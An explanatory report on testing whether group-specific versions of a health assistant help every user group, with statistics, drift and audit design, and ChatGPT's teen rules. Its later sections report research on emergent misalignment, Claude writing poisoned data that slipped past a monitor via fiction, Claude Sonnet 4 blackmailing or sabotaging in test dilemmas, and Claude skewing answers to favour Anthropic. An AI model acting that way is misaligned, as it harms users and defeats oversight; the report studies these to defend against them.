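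But a company that runs 16 comparisons will often get an unusual result by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so 5% becomes about 0.3%. The generic model would then have to win at least 65 of the 100.

The correction works in the company's favor, since it makes harm harder to establish. A test that finds no harm may also just have had too few people in it. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, therefore put the burden of proof on the developer. They measure the smallest gain that any group gets:

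γ = min_g [L_g(h_0) − L_g(h_g)]

The null hypothesis is that γ is below zero, meaning at least one group loses. The alternative is that every group gains at least ε, an amount the developer chooses in advance. A company that tests each group separately for a gain needs no Bonferroni correction, because it can claim that no group is worse off only if every group passes.

A model's average error can fall even when the model gets worse for most groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added sex, race and immigration status to a model tested on 24,720 census records. Its overall error fell from 19.5% to 19.3%, but error rose for six of the eight groups. For the 667 nonwhite men in one group, it rose from 21.6% to 24.4%. The average improved because error fell by 0.4 percentage points in the group with 60% of the records.

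### How many people a test needs

Even the best test can't confirm a small gain with few people. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculate the minimum for outcomes that are either right or wrong. If k yes-or-no attributes define the groups, each group needs at least

m = ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people. Here v is the highest acceptable error, defined as the average of two rates, how often the test confirms a gain that isn't there and how often it misses a real one. Guessing gives 50%.

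The health company has two attributes, profession and language, so k = 2. With v = 25%, the numerator is ln(1 + 4 × 4 × 0.25), or ln 5, which is about 1.61. For a gain of one percentage point, the denominator is ln(1.0001), or about 0.0001.

| Smallest gain to confirm | People per group | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,100 | 64,400 |
| 2 points | 4,020 | 16,100 |
| 5 points | 650 | 2,600 |
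| 10 points | 160 | 650 |

With groups smaller than these, no test can keep its error rate below 25% in every possible situation, and even with larger groups a test may still exceed that rate. A 25% error rate is also a lenient standard. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain would need about 62,000 people per group under the same worst-case assumptions.

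The formula also assumes that the groups are equally large, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call optimistic. If the company sets aside a fifth of its ratings for testing, clinicians who write in other languages will have 600 test ratings. Even if those came from 600 different people, and every other group were just as small, the company could not reliably confirm gains of less than about 5 points. Training a group's own model has a separate data requirement, so a group can have enough data for training or testing but not both.

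The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right on every request. Two versions of the same assistant will usually succeed or fail together. If they differ on only a tenth of requests, the company needs about a tenth as many people, or 1,610 per group to detect a one-point gain. It can run a small pilot to estimate how often its versions differ before it decides how many people to recruit.

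Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and slightly raises the number of people needed in each, so the total needed grows quickly. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a dataset of 50,000 people is large enough to test for a one-point gain with at most three such attributes. The later formula, with its 25% limit, allows only one. Cornelis and colleagues also consider a dataset with a record for each of 8 billion people. Once a model uses 17 yes-or-no attributes, even that dataset cannot guarantee an error below 25%, because it leaves only about 61,000 people in each of 131,072 groups.

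### Hospital stays

Cornelis and colleagues applied their limits to records from a large hospital's intensive care units. They trained neural networks, with and without age and race as inputs, to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days, and tested them on 13,337 patients.

| Group | Test patients | Change in error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | −0.6 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | −0.4 |
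| Nonwhite, over 45 | 3,052 | +0.3 |
| Nonwhite, 18 to 45 | 696 | +2.2 |

White patients appear to have gained and nonwhite patients to have lost, but the dataset is too small to confirm this. The researchers wanted to confirm gains as small as 0.2 points, and every possible test on this dataset has a worst-case error above 40%, close to guessing. By their formula, a test would need about 400,000 people per group. The apparent loss among younger nonwhite patients comes to 15 people. Cornelis and colleagues expect that a developer in this position would keep the generic model. That seems right, since the data can't rule out harm and the overall gain is only about a quarter of a point.

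The result was different when the models predicted the length of the stay instead of a yes-or-no answer. Predictions improved for all four groups, and the lower limit on a test's error was under 5%. A numerical prediction can be slightly better or worse, so each patient provides more information. The evidence of a gain was still weak. The researchers accepted it because the smallest group gain, 0.0021 on their scale, was above their threshold of 0.002, but that threshold leaves no margin for chance.

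### What counts as better for a language model

A health answer can be accurate and clear but badly suited to the reader, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong like a classifier's prediction. The company has to choose a score before it can apply either condition, and the obvious choices are users' ratings and the results of a task.

For ratings, it can show users two answers to their own question, one from each version, in random order and without labels. If they must pick one, there are no ties, which is the formula's worst case. A 5-point gain then means that the group's own version wins 52.5% of comparisons and loses 47.5%, and confirming it takes at least 650 people per group. Letting users say "no difference" reduces the noise, as does asking them to score each answer. For numerical scores whose differences follow a bell curve, Cornelis and colleagues give the minimum as

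m = (σ²/ε²) × ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two answers' scores. If scores run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.3, confirming an average gain of 0.05 takes at least 58 people per group, and a gain of 0.01 takes about 1,450. The formula counts independent observations, so 58 ratings from one enthusiastic pharmacist won't do. Using an AI judge would be cheaper, but the company would then be measuring the judge's idea of what clinicians like.

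Ratings are a reasonable measure for tone and level of detail, but not for safeguards. Teenagers might well rate the adult version of an assistant above the one with extra safeguards, and the teenage version would then fail the envy-freeness test because its safeguards were working as intended. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions depend on accuracy being a good measure of what benefits a group. For safeguards, the company should measure what happens after people read the answer. It could ask lay users to work out a dose for a hypothetical child, or to say which symptoms need urgent care, and count the correct responses.

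A single score is rarely enough to show that no group is made worse off. When Cornelis and colleagues predicted the length of hospital stays, predictions for patients over 45 became more accurate, but the explanations of those predictions became worse by one measure. A version for lay users could likewise get higher ratings while its users make more dosing mistakes, so the company should require that neither measure gets worse. A version could pass both tests and still be less honest about weak evidence, so the company should also test shared values separately.

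The company should also test the whole system, not just the adapters. If its router sends some lay users to the clinicians' version, their scores should count toward the lay group's result. Otherwise each adapter could pass when tested on the users it was built for, while the test leaves out the people the router misclassified.

### When the company cannot run the test

A large gain is easy to confirm. A few dozen clinicians would be enough to show that the full answer to dosage questions suits them better. But if the company uses the same adapter for every question, its effect on the other answers may be too small to measure. To avoid this problem, the company can use the adapter only for dosage questions and the generic model for the rest.

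Merging groups also helps. Ustun and colleagues start with one classifier and split it by one attribute at a time, keeping a split only if the resulting groups prefer their own versions on held-out data. This might produce separate classifiers for younger and older men but a single one for all women. The health company could likewise use one adapter for all clinicians. It should still check the results for each of the two language groups as well as it can, since the average across all clinicians can hide a loss in the smaller group.

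If the test has too few people, the company can pay to recruit more. Recruiting 650 clinicians who write in other languages is expensive but possible, and an extra rating from that group improves the test far more than another from a lay English speaker. The company should base the threshold ε on what a loss would mean for users. It shouldn't raise ε just to make the test feasible, because a test that can detect only 10-point changes can't reliably detect a 4-point loss.

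When none of this works, the group should get the generic model. That guarantees rationality, though the group may still envy another version, as the clinicians in the first table would. A company with enough data can choose the best of several versions for each group. In the kidney study, the shared model's error for Black women was 55.5%, worse than a coin flip, and a model trained only on their records cut it by more than 30 percentage points. The company should confirm its choice on new users, because the version that scores best in a small test often does so partly by chance.

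If using an attribute brings no demonstrable gain, the company also has little reason to ask everyone for it. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a training method that aims to avoid harming groups and does not need access to sensitive attributes. To check the result for a particular group, a developer still needs some people who are known to belong to it. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that a developer that collects race or ethnicity only for this purpose should tell people that it will use their answers to evaluate the model and not to tailor its predictions.

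## Testing that shared values hold under every adapter

A clinicians' adapter can give clinicians the dosing tables they want, beat the generic model in every comparison for that group, and still make the assistant less honest about vaccines. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the company trains the adapter mostly on ratings of ordinary clinical answers, but the model adds BAx to its computation for every request, whatever the topic.

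The spillover is easy to see in a rank-1 adapter, where A is a single row of numbers, a, and B is a single column, b. The adapter adds b multiplied by a·x, which measures how well the input x matches the pattern a. If a typical dosage question gives a·x = 1 and a question about vaccine side effects gives 0.6, the vaccine question gets 60% of the change that the company meant for dosage questions. It would get none only if a·x were 0, and ordinary training doesn't push a·x to 0 for topics that the data doesn't cover.

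### Value drift after ordinary fine-tuning

*VISA* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of side effect, which the paper calls value drift, as how far a model moves on four cultural scales after training: tradition against secular reason, survival against self-expression, collectivism against individualism, and traditional against progressive gender roles. The model answered 60 questions on these scales, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with a fixed reference answer and picked the one that leaned further in a given direction, such as toward individualism.

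They then trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, which contain no opinions about gender roles.

| Model | Training | Value drift | Accuracy in mathematics | Accuracy minus drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | None | 0 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| | Ordinary | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.262 |
| | VISA | 0.078 | 0.386 | 0.308 |
| 8 billion weights | None | 0 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| | Ordinary | 0.077 | 0.577 | 0.500 |
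| | VISA | 0.044 | 0.576 | 0.532 |

VISA reduces drift by using a separate model to rewrite the training examples so that they express a chosen mix of values but keep their content. To choose the mix, the method briefly trains a copy of the model on data rewritten with each of several mixes, then moves toward those that best combined accuracy with low drift. This cut drift by 35% in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one, with almost no loss in mathematics performance.

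The last column ranks the options the same way as the reward Chen and colleagues used to steer the search. By that measure, the smaller model did better with no training than with any of the training methods, including VISA. The health company may likewise have to choose between using an adapter that improves ratings only slightly and using none.

The experiment has some gaps. An untrained model has a drift of 0 by definition, so the results don't show how much the score would move if someone tested the same model twice. The ordinary training changed all the weights instead of adding an adapter. A shift toward individualism doesn't necessarily breach any shared value, so the company would need to measure drift in what it has promised to keep constant, such as honesty about weak evidence.

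In VISA's main design, a small second model rewrites the base model's answers to fit a set of target values, so the base model doesn't need retraining. The rewriter's reward combines closeness to those values with a content check, which tests whether the original answer and the rewrite each support the other's statements. The trained rewriter scored 0.87 out of 1 on this check. Gemini 3 Pro, working from prompts, came closer to the target values (0.75 to 0.76, against 0.71) but scored at most 0.61 on the content check.

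The health company could use this design to write one factual answer and then produce lay and clinical versions of it. A tester could compare each version with the original line by line, but this comparison would probably miss changes of emphasis.

### Narrow training that spreads

Drift is mild compared with the effects of some narrow training. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

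Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the control experiments in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment. Training on insecure code caused almost none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. The model trained on unrequested insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

The control that gave a reason for the request is the most useful one for the health company, because the code was just as insecure and only the request differed. Many clinicians will prefer answers without safety warnings. If the training prompt identifies the user as a pharmacist who asked for no reminders, the missing warning has an innocent explanation. Without that context, the model might learn that warnings don't matter. Recording the reason in each training example takes little work and probably makes the change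 less likely to spread.

Later work has found the effect well beyond code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists other causes, including incorrect advice and even harmless or unrelated data. Incorrect advice is closest to the health company's situation, since its raters can't always tell whether an answer is true. Still, most of its ratings will reward good answers, so its model is far more likely to drift than to become malicious.

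The spread seems to happen because general misbehavior is easier to learn than misbehavior limited to one topic. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes research in which models trained on different bad datasets developed much the same internal representation of general misalignment, which a single direction in the activations can capture. A rank-1 adapter adds a change in a single direction, so keeping the rank low doesn't prevent the spread.

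Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also found that a model can learn the narrow behavior alone if training includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For an answer that either includes a caveat or leaves it out, one form of it is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where q is the original model's probability of including the caveat and p is the adapted model's. If q is 90%, a drop to 85% gives a D of 0.012, and a drop to 50% gives 0.51, about 40 times as much. The health company could apply such a penalty on every topic where the groups should get the same substance, and leave it out for dosage detail. It would protect only the topics on the company's list.

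### Data that passes screening

The company could also try to remove bad examples before training. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this kind of screening is. They told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model, and let Claude practice against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play.

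The contest was deliberately one-sided, and nobody is optimizing clinicians' ratings to corrupt the assistant. But the result shows that harmful training data can look harmless when each example is checked on its own. Screening is worth doing to catch obvious problems, but the company still has to test each adapter after training it.

### Teaching reasons instead of test answers

If bad habits spread from narrow data, good ones might spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would make good habits spread. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on different kinds of data.

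| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behavior did little until they included reasons. The advice data, in which the AI only talks to a user and never has to act, worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with 1/28 as much text. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

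The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit that covered other kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases carried over less well. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

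So the health company must keep its consistency test questions out of every adapter's training data. An adapter trained to say "the evidence for this supplement is weak" about 50 supplements may pass a test on those 50 but still overstate the benefits of a new knee operation.

Anthropic's experience since then has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak results from test-like cases and suggests that the advice data's success is not typical. Together with the research on insecure code, it might also suggest that bad behavior spreads more easily than good, though no experiment here compares the two directly. Either way, the company would be unwise to assume that a principle taught in one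 context will hold in the rest.

### In the base model or in every adapter?

The company could teach its shared values once, in the model underneath all the adapters, or repeat them in each adapter's training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the best argument for starting with the shared model. The researchers trained models on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behavior before giving them the usual alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. So what a model has already learned about its values affects what it learns from later examples, and that should also apply to ratings from clinicians.

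It is less clear that values in the shared model survive adapter training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that later training also targeted harmlessness. Training an adapter on ratings may work against those gains. In a related project, AI agents designed the alignment training, and Anthropic reports that the best method held up in a separate audit and on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

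Repeating the values in each adapter addresses this weakness. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, reports that three measures reduce emergent misalignment on standard tests: mixing other data into the training set; training on helpful, honest and harmless behavior; and inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behavior in the training prompt so that the model doesn't learn to do it by default. But a standard test may not resemble the conversations an adapter learned from, so the company should also test its clinicians' adapter in the middle of clinical conversations.

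Relying only on the adapters would be worse, because anyone who falls back to the generic model would get a model without the extra training, and the company would have to retrain four adapters whenever it changed a shared rule. The company should give the extra training to both the generic model and the adapters. If 3 million tokens of good advice data are enough for one adapter, four adapters need 12 million tokens of training on the same text, which takes little compute. The adapters will still differ in how well they learn the text, because the rest of their data differs.

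### A single model can treat people unequally too

Giving everyone the generic model would remove the differences between adapters, but that model can still respond differently to different people. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Evans, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Users would expect the same estimate in all three cases and couldn't tell from the answer that it had changed.

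Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, gave models the same prompts with and without telling them who the user was. Each model's weights stayed the same, but how safely it answered dangerous requests and how well it performed ordinary tasks both varied with the user's identity.

More information about a user can also improve one aspect of safety and worsen another. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) asked five models for advice in 30 everyday situations on behalf of 10 invented people, with and without stored facts about each person.

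| Model | Harmful advice, without facts | Harmful advice, with facts | Invented details, without facts | Invented details, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 13.0% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 17.0% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 11.7% |

Harmful advice became less common in every model, but the assistants also started to make up facts, apparently because knowing a little about a person led them to guess the rest. A list of things the assistant might not know, such as the user's health or dependents, reduced invented details to between 1.7% and 4.0%. Each percentage comes from 300 answers scored by another AI model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the pattern is the same in all five models.

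Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a fictional scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. If the health company sells its clinicians' version under a separate brand, it should therefore run the tests with that version's name and system prompt.

### Building the consistency test

The test should cover all four adapters and the generic model. Comparing the adapters only with one another would miss any fault they all inherit from the shared model, because they would all give the same bad answer.

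The company first needs a fixed set of requests that test its shared values. Some should tempt the assistant to break a hard limit. Others should test a principle in an ordinary situation, for example by asking about a treatment with weak evidence. These should be real requests rather than questions about the assistant's values, because a model's descriptions of its values can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model could report different beliefs depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what the model itself thinks.

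A judge then needs to know which differences matter. Litvak and Liu wrote two lists by hand for each situation. One names the facts about a person that a good answer would use or ask about, and the other names the few facts that could make the advice unsafe if the assistant missed them. The judge sees the lists and the assistant doesn't. The health company could write a similar sheet for each request, based on its earlier decisions about what may differ. For a question about taking a painkiller every day, it might produce these results:

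| Part of the answer | Lay version | Clinicians' version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose | Stated | Same figure | Matches, as it must |
| Kidney disease | Advice to ask a pharmacist first | Table of adjusted doses | Permitted difference |
| Tone | Warm | Brisk | Permitted difference |
| Evidence for long-term use | "Well established" | "Limited" | Forbidden difference |

A single similarity score would combine all four rows. The dosing table, which is the reason for having two versions, would lower the score, while the two words in the last row might barely affect it. The judge shouldn't be told which adapter wrote an answer, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

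*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds three safeguards to this kind of test. It compares each trained model with a control trained on similar but harmless data, tests topics outside the training data, and measures loss of ability separately. The third matters because an adapter that garbles an answer about drug interactions has become less competent, and it needs a different fix from one that has become less honest.

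### Changing only the user's identity

The second half of the test sends the same request several times and changes only the description of the user. In the live system, that description may affect both the router's choice of adapter and the text that the model reads, so the company should vary the two separately. Suppose it counts how often answers about a doubtful treatment admit that the evidence is weak:

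| Version | User described as a lay person | User described as a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 90% | 96% |
| Lay adapter | 70% | 76% |
| Clinicians' adapter | 91% | 97% |

Describing the user as a lay person lowers the rate by 6 points under every version. That fault is in the shared model, so removing the adapters wouldn't fix it. The lay adapter lowers the rate by another 20 points whoever the user is, so that drop comes from the adapter's training. If the company had tested only the normal pairings, lay users with the lay adapter and clinicians with theirs, it would have seen a 27-point gap without being able to tell how much came from each cause.

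Finding a gap of 20 points takes a few dozen answers from each version, but showing that no meaningful gap exists takes far more. If two versions both acknowledge weak evidence 90% of the time, the company needs about 1,700 answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 3 points of each other, at the usual 5% error rate.

### How many clean answers are enough?

Hard limits need a different calculation, because the acceptable rate of violations is close to zero. If an adapter breaks a limit with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a violation is

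(1 − p)^n

To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.1%. That gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So the company needs about 3,000 clean answers per adapter, or 12,000 for four adapters, and another 3,000 for the generic model. As with the tests for gains, the company doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if every version must pass.

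If an adapter breaks the limit once, the company can still reach the same conclusion by planning for a larger test from the start. A test that allows one violation needs about 4,740 answers, and one that allows two needs about 6,290. The larger tests are fairer to good adapters, because a test of 3,000 that allows no violations fails many of them:

| True rate of violations | Chance of 3,000 clean answers |
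|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

Four adapters that each break the limit once in 10,000 trials on average have only a 30% chance of all passing. The company may then want to retrain a failed adapter and retest it until it passes. But an adapter with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests. Each new attempt should therefore use fresh questions and a stricter standard.

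A violation rate below 0.1% may still be unsafe, because it allows up to 1,000 violations in a million requests like those in the test. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers per adapter with no violations found, which is practical only if an AI model judges them. If that judge misses half of all violations, the company needs twice as many answers to support the same claim.

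The trials also have to be independent, and repeated answers to the same question are not. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a test for emergent misalignment with 56 questions and 1,000 answers to each. This measures the rate on those 56 questions very precisely but gives much less information about other questions. Suppose the health company asks 60 questions 50 times each and gets 3,000 clean answers. If an adapter tends to always pass or always fail a given question, the company has in effect run 60 trials and can conclude only that the adapter fails on fewer than about 5% of such questions. It would learn more by asking 3,000 different questions once each.

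### Adapters mixed by weight

These numbers apply only if the company can list its versions. It can't do that when a router mixes adapters by weight, because every change in the proportions creates a slightly different model. Even if each adapter passes the test alone, a blend may still fail, since a network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights. CuMA's 28 possible pairs per layer give 784 combinations across two layers, even before counting different proportions.

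The company could restrict the router to a short list of mixtures. For example, it could let the router combine any two of the four adapters in a 25/75, 50/50 or 75/25 split, with the same split at every layer. That would allow 18 mixtures, plus the 4 single adapters. At 3,000 answers each, testing all 22 would take 66,000 answers.

Otherwise, it can test the whole system. It would send the router 3,000 test requests, with user profiles in the same proportions as its real users, and check the answers from the resulting mixtures. If all are clean, the average rate of violations is below 0.1%. But clinicians who write in other languages would account for only about 90 of those requests, and 90 clean answers show only that their rate is below about 3.3%. To give them the same assurance as everyone else, the company would need 3,000 requests with their profiles and would have to repeat the test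 whenever it retrained the router.

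## Auditing the differences and disclosing them

A regulator, or a hospital that buys the health assistant, may want to check the company's tests instead of trusting them. Those tests require a list of adapters and a way to switch between them, which an outsider with only a chat window doesn't have. The company therefore needs to keep records that let someone else work out who got which version and why.

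### What an auditor has to establish

| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which versions exist? | A dated register of every base model, adapter, system prompt and filter in use, including versions on trial |
| What did the company train each one to change? | The source of the training data, whose ratings it contains, and which behaviors could and could not change |
| Who goes where? | The routing rule or the trained router, its thresholds and fallback, and a log of which version answered each request |
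| How often is the router wrong? | Its choices for a sample of users whose group the company has verified, with errors in both directions for each group |
| Does the same person get the same treatment twice? | Whatever it takes to rerun a request: the exact version, all the text the model read and the random seed |

An auditor who knows only about a model's adult and teen versions would miss a trial version. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 safety assessment by a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes a tester who posed as a teenager who had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices. During the conversation, the tester saw a notice that they were giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT, along with a question about which of two responses they preferred.

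The last question in the table is hard to answer because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose one version tells people to see a pharmacist in 80% of its answers to a certain question. If two people ask it that question, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that only one of them will be told to see a pharmacist, even though the same weights answered both. An auditor has to measure this variation before attributing a difference to the adapters. Altiorem's *Fake friend* summarizes a 2025 test that measured it by sending ChatGPT's model 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 20 times each. Twenty repeats are enough to reveal an inconsistent safeguard, but they measure an 80% rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

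A small predictor can avoid this randomness. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* gives a way to turn a multi-group predictor that picks at random into a fixed one, so that the same patient always gets the same prediction. The method works whenever a computer can put the inputs in order. It needs almost no extra data, but each prediction takes more computing. A fixed predictor guarantees the same result only for the same input, however. If a router uses a person's account history, its input changes every day, and the person can be moved from one version to another even if they haven't changed.

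### Named adapters or a single model

If the clinicians' adapter overstates the evidence for a treatment, the company can switch it off the same day and give clinicians the generic model until it has a replacement. Nobody else's answers change, so the other versions need no new tests. The company would have to retrain the shared weights or change the prompt to fix the same fault in a single model used by everyone, and then check every group again. An auditor can also isolate an adapter's effect by sending the same request with and without it.

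With a single model, an auditor has about a fifth as many answers to test as with a generic model and four adapters, and a fault that a journalist finds on one account probably appears on others too. Separate versions also make it easier to mislead an auditor. A company could submit its generic model for inspection and serve a different one to one group, whose members would be unlikely to notice because they see only their own answers.

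However, a single model that reads users' profiles and earlier messages may treat people differently in ways that nobody has listed, as Claude did in its estimates about the AI investment bubble. An auditor can find such a difference only by guessing which profiles to try, and once someone finds it, the company can't fix it by removing an adapter.

A short list of adapters, used one at a time, therefore seems easier to audit than a single model that adapts to its users, as long as the auditor can see the list and choose which version answers. Without that access, the single model is likely to be easier to audit. If a router blends the adapters, they lose most of their advantage because the versions no longer form a short list.

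### Why badly served groups are hard to find

Suppose the assistant misjudges whether a message is urgent 40% of the time for women who write in Portuguese and for men who write in English, and never for anyone else. If the four combinations of sex and language are equally common, the error rate is 20% for each sex and each language, so an auditor who checks sex and language separately will find no difference.

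Checking every combination of attributes is practical only when there are few attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups, which a computer can check, but forty define about 12 billion billion.

Kearns and colleagues proved in 2018 that no shortcut for auditing subgroup fairness is likely to work in every case. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* describes such auditing as "computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the groups". Weak agnostic learning means looking for a rule that only has to do slightly better than guessing, in noisy data that no rule fits perfectly.

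An auditor can take all the messages that were not urgent and mark the ones the assistant wrongly flagged. If a group of users has an unusually high false-alarm rate, the rule that defines the group predicts the marks better than guessing does. So anyone who can learn such rules can audit. The reverse also holds, because someone could present the noisy labels from any learning problem of this kind as an assistant's mistakes. A fast auditor that always succeeded would therefore solve that problem too, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can do so in the worst case, even for some simple kinds of rule.

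The worst case may be rare. Ordinary learning software, such as the decision trees that MCGrad uses, often finds badly served groups in practice. But a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist, so an audit report should state which groups the auditor searched and how.

Checking a group that someone has already named is much easier than finding one, because the auditor only has to measure the error rate among enough of its members. Complaints are valuable because they can identify such a group. If several Portuguese-speaking women report that the assistant dismissed their symptoms, the auditor knows which group to check. Outside auditors depend on these reports more than the company does, because they rarely have the data on users' attributes that a learning algorithm would need to find the groups.

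The result applies equally to adapters and single models. Separate versions help an auditor examine the groups the company thought to name, but each version can still fail a smaller group within the group it was tuned for.

### The under-18 rules in ChatGPT

ChatGPT for Teens shows how much outsiders can learn about a model version made for one user group when the developer publishes its rules but keeps most of its records private.

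OpenAI made four commitments for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). ChatGPT should put their safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to them, so OpenAI presents the teen rules as the same principles applied to different circumstances.

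The product followed on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Most of the other changes concern schoolwork and parents:

- Study Mode guides a student through a problem with questions, and a reminder suggests it when a teenager seems to want an assignment done for them.
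- Teenagers or their parents can set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.
- A parent with a linked account can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receives alerts in some high-risk situations, now including eating disorders.

### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets the teen version. For everyone else, a model estimates age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's signals as the account's age, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. The estimate can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may start getting the teen one.

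When that happens, OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify age. Adults can appeal to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI removes the account from the teen version and stops estimating its owner's age.

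OpenAI concedes on the help page that age prediction is "not perfect", but gives no error rate there or in its announcements. It has added under-18 evaluations to the reports it publishes with new models, but the topics it lists, such as self-harm and violence, concern how a model responds to teenagers rather than whether the system recognizes them. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. A person who hasn't logged in has no account history for the router to use.

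The only public error rate for ChatGPT's age detection is secondhand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would put 12 million of them in the adult version. The rate may have improved since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version but doesn't give a rate. If ChatGPT has about 900 million adult users, misclassifying even 1% of them would affect 9 million people.

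Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* raises the question of what accuracy would be good enough. The answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as in the misrouting calculation for clinicians. A 13-year-old placed in the adult version by mistake loses protections and has no reason to complain, whereas an adult placed in the teen version loses some content and can appeal.

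### Training, prompts or filters?

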